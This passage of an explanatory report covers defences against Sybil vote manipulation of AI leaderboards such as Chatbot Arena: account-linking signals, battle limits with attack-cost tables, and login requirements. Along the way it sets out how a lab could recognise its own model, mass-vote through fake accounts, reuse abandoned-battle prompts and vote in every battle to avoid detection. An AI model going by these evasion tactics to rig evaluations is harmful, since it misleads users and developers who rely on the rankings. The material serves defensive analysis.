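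Lists of culprits from past cases are useful but imperfect. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, used labels from a 2022 giveaway of crypto tokens by Hop Protocol. They wrote each wallet's history as a string of symbols for the timing and type of its transactions, then measured how well a standard compression program could shrink two histories together. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between histories *x* and *y* is

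$$\frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x), C(y))}{\max(C(x), C(y))}$$

Suppose each history takes 1,000 bytes by itself. If both come from the same script, they may take only 1,200 bytes together, for a distance of 0.2. Unrelated histories might take 1,900, for a distance of 0.9.

Among the ten wallets closest to a labelled Sybil wallet, 75% were also Sybil wallets, which is better than chance because only 33% of all wallets in the test were Sybil wallets. The paper also emphasises that 92% of Sybil wallets had at least one other among their ten closest, which is lower than the 98% expected if the ten were picked at random.

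The 75% would be much lower where Sybil wallets are rare. If only 1% of wallets were Sybils and the method improved the odds by the same factor, about 6% of the closest wallets would be Sybils. Behaviour also changes over time, and the accuracy of the closest match fell from 69% to 62% when the researchers matched later activity with earlier activity. They have not yet tried the method on a second giveaway.

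The platform often has the best labels for which accounts are fake. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) is based on labels that Renren supplied.

A platform can test how well it detects linked accounts by planting some itself. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the fake accounts that researchers had created, almost all of them after users had reported them. Arena would get no such reports, because its voters can't see one another. It could recruit helpers to run several accounts each, count how many of those accounts its software links, and leave their votes out of the ranking. To estimate how many honest people the software links by mistake, Arena could invite a random sample of flagged voters to show that they are separate people.

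### Linking accounts in an arena

Shared targets are a much weaker signal in an arena than on Facebook, because the arena chooses which models each voter sees, while Facebook users choose which pages to like. With 8,256 possible pairs of models, two accounts that each vote in 50 random battles will share only 0.3 pairs on average, even if the same person runs both.

The signal returns if the attacker votes only when the target appears. Suppose a lab can always recognise its own model and casts 33 votes from each of two accounts. Only 128 pairs include the model, so the two accounts will share about 8.5 pairs on average, compared with 0.13 for two unrelated accounts with 33 votes each. An attacker who votes in every battle avoids this pattern.

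Other signals depend less on which models meet:

| Signal | What could link the accounts | An innocent explanation | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They start and stop together | News of a model's launch | Arena |
| Network address | They use the same address or neighbouring ones | An office, university or phone network | Arena |
| Device | They use the same browser and settings | A shared computer or a common phone | Arena |
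| Prompts | They use the same questions or template | A popular puzzle | Arena, and outsiders in part where it releases prompts |
| Abandoned battles | They leave most battles without voting | Impatient visitors | Arena |

Prompt similarity may be the first of these signals to lose its value, because a language model can write any number of different questions.

Linking accounts allows evidence that is too weak to flag any one of them to be combined. Suppose 20 accounts each vote in five battles involving a model that normally wins 55% of the time, and every vote is for that model. About 5% of honest voters would do the same, so no single account looks suspicious. If Arena finds that all 20 accounts used the same device, it can test their votes together. The chance that 100 honest, independent votes would all go to the model is about 1 in 10²⁶.

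This reasoning works only if Arena linked the accounts without looking at their votes. If it searched through thousands of accounts for 20 that always backed the same model, their agreement would prove nothing. Shared tastes could also explain a milder pattern, since students in one class, for example, may have similar questions and preferences.

Twenty employees who each vote once for their company's model are not Sybil accounts, even if they ignore the answers, and they would all pass identity checks. Arena could still notice them if they voted from the company's network.

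When the evidence is uncertain, Arena could reduce the weight of a group's votes instead of deleting them. *ZAPs* (Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and colleagues, 2026) describes a crypto rewards system that applies graduated penalties to suspicious wallets, which limits the harm to honest users. Three of its authors work for the company that built the system, so its reported success needs outside confirmation.

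### The price of 45,000 battles

The cost formula in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows how much limiting the number of battles per account might help against the simulated attacker who opened 45,000 battles to put a Gemini model first. The next table assumes a fixed lifetime limit for each account, includes the paper's $440 estimate for training software to recognise the model, and uses three illustrative account prices.

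| Battles per account | Accounts needed | Total cost at $0.10 per account | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | $890 | $4,940 | $45,440 |
| 50 | 900 | $530 | $1,340 | $9,440 |
| 100 | 450 | $485 | $890 | $4,940 |
| 1,000 | 45 | $445 | $485 | $890 |

Limiting the number of battles per account does little when accounts are easy to get, and it helps less if the limit resets every day. At 50 battles per account per day, an attacker who needs 45,000 battles must have 900 accounts to finish in one day, but only ten to finish in 90 days. A daily limit therefore defends better against a bettor with a deadline than against a lab that wants a lasting reputation.

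The paper suggests basing the limit on honest users' behavior, such as their median number of votes. But a limit at the median could restrict nearly half of honest users. Chatbot Arena's early voters averaged 2.7 votes each, so a lifetime limit near that level would also remove most of the information the site gets from its regular visitors.

Arena could instead make each action more expensive for the attacker. This attack takes 45,000 battles, so every cent that a CAPTCHA adds to the cost of a battle adds $450 to the total. Requiring a new prompt each time could cost the attacker far more, because the software that recognises the model needs training on each prompt. The paper estimates that this training costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles.

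That total depends on whether Arena also rejects prompts from abandoned battles. If it rejects only prompts that someone has already voted on, the attacker can reuse a prompt until the target appears and needs new prompts for only the 696 votes, at a cost of about $1,500. To make the rule effective, Arena would have to track prompts from abandoned battles too. It would also have to make exceptions for honest visitors who ask a common question.

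None of this stops a lab that can recognise its model's answers by checking its own server records. Such a lab doesn't need the recognition software and can use a new prompt every time at almost no cost, so the price of accounts matters most.

### Requiring a login

The same paper calls authentication the most effective way to raise the price of an account. A site can require an email address, a social-media profile or a phone number. Most honest visitors already have one of these, but an attacker needs hundreds. A login also links a person's votes over months and across devices, which provides more data for the tests of individual voters.

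Requiring a login also gives the site more personal data to protect. People paste work documents and personal problems into chatbots, and the login ties those conversations to a name or phone number. Yu and colleagues warned in 2006 that asking for sensitive information could scare away many users.

The people who leave may have different tastes from those who stay. Suppose 40% of an arena's votes come from people who refuse to log in. If a model wins 55% of their votes and 50% of everyone else's, its overall win rate falls from 52% to 50% when they leave. That lowers its score by about 14 points, more than the 11 points that 696 false votes added in an earlier example. The size of this effect in a real arena is uncertain, but the manipulation paper cites research in which paid online workers rated computer-generated text very differently from schoolteachers.

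An arena can measure the effect of requiring a login before it does so. It could make the login optional for a few months and compare how logged-in and anonymous users vote on the same pairs of models, with similar prompts. If the two groups vote alike, the arena could count only the logged-in votes and still let everyone else use the site anonymously. If they don't, the difference could come from honest people who value their privacy or from false accounts, and the arena would need its other signals to find out which.
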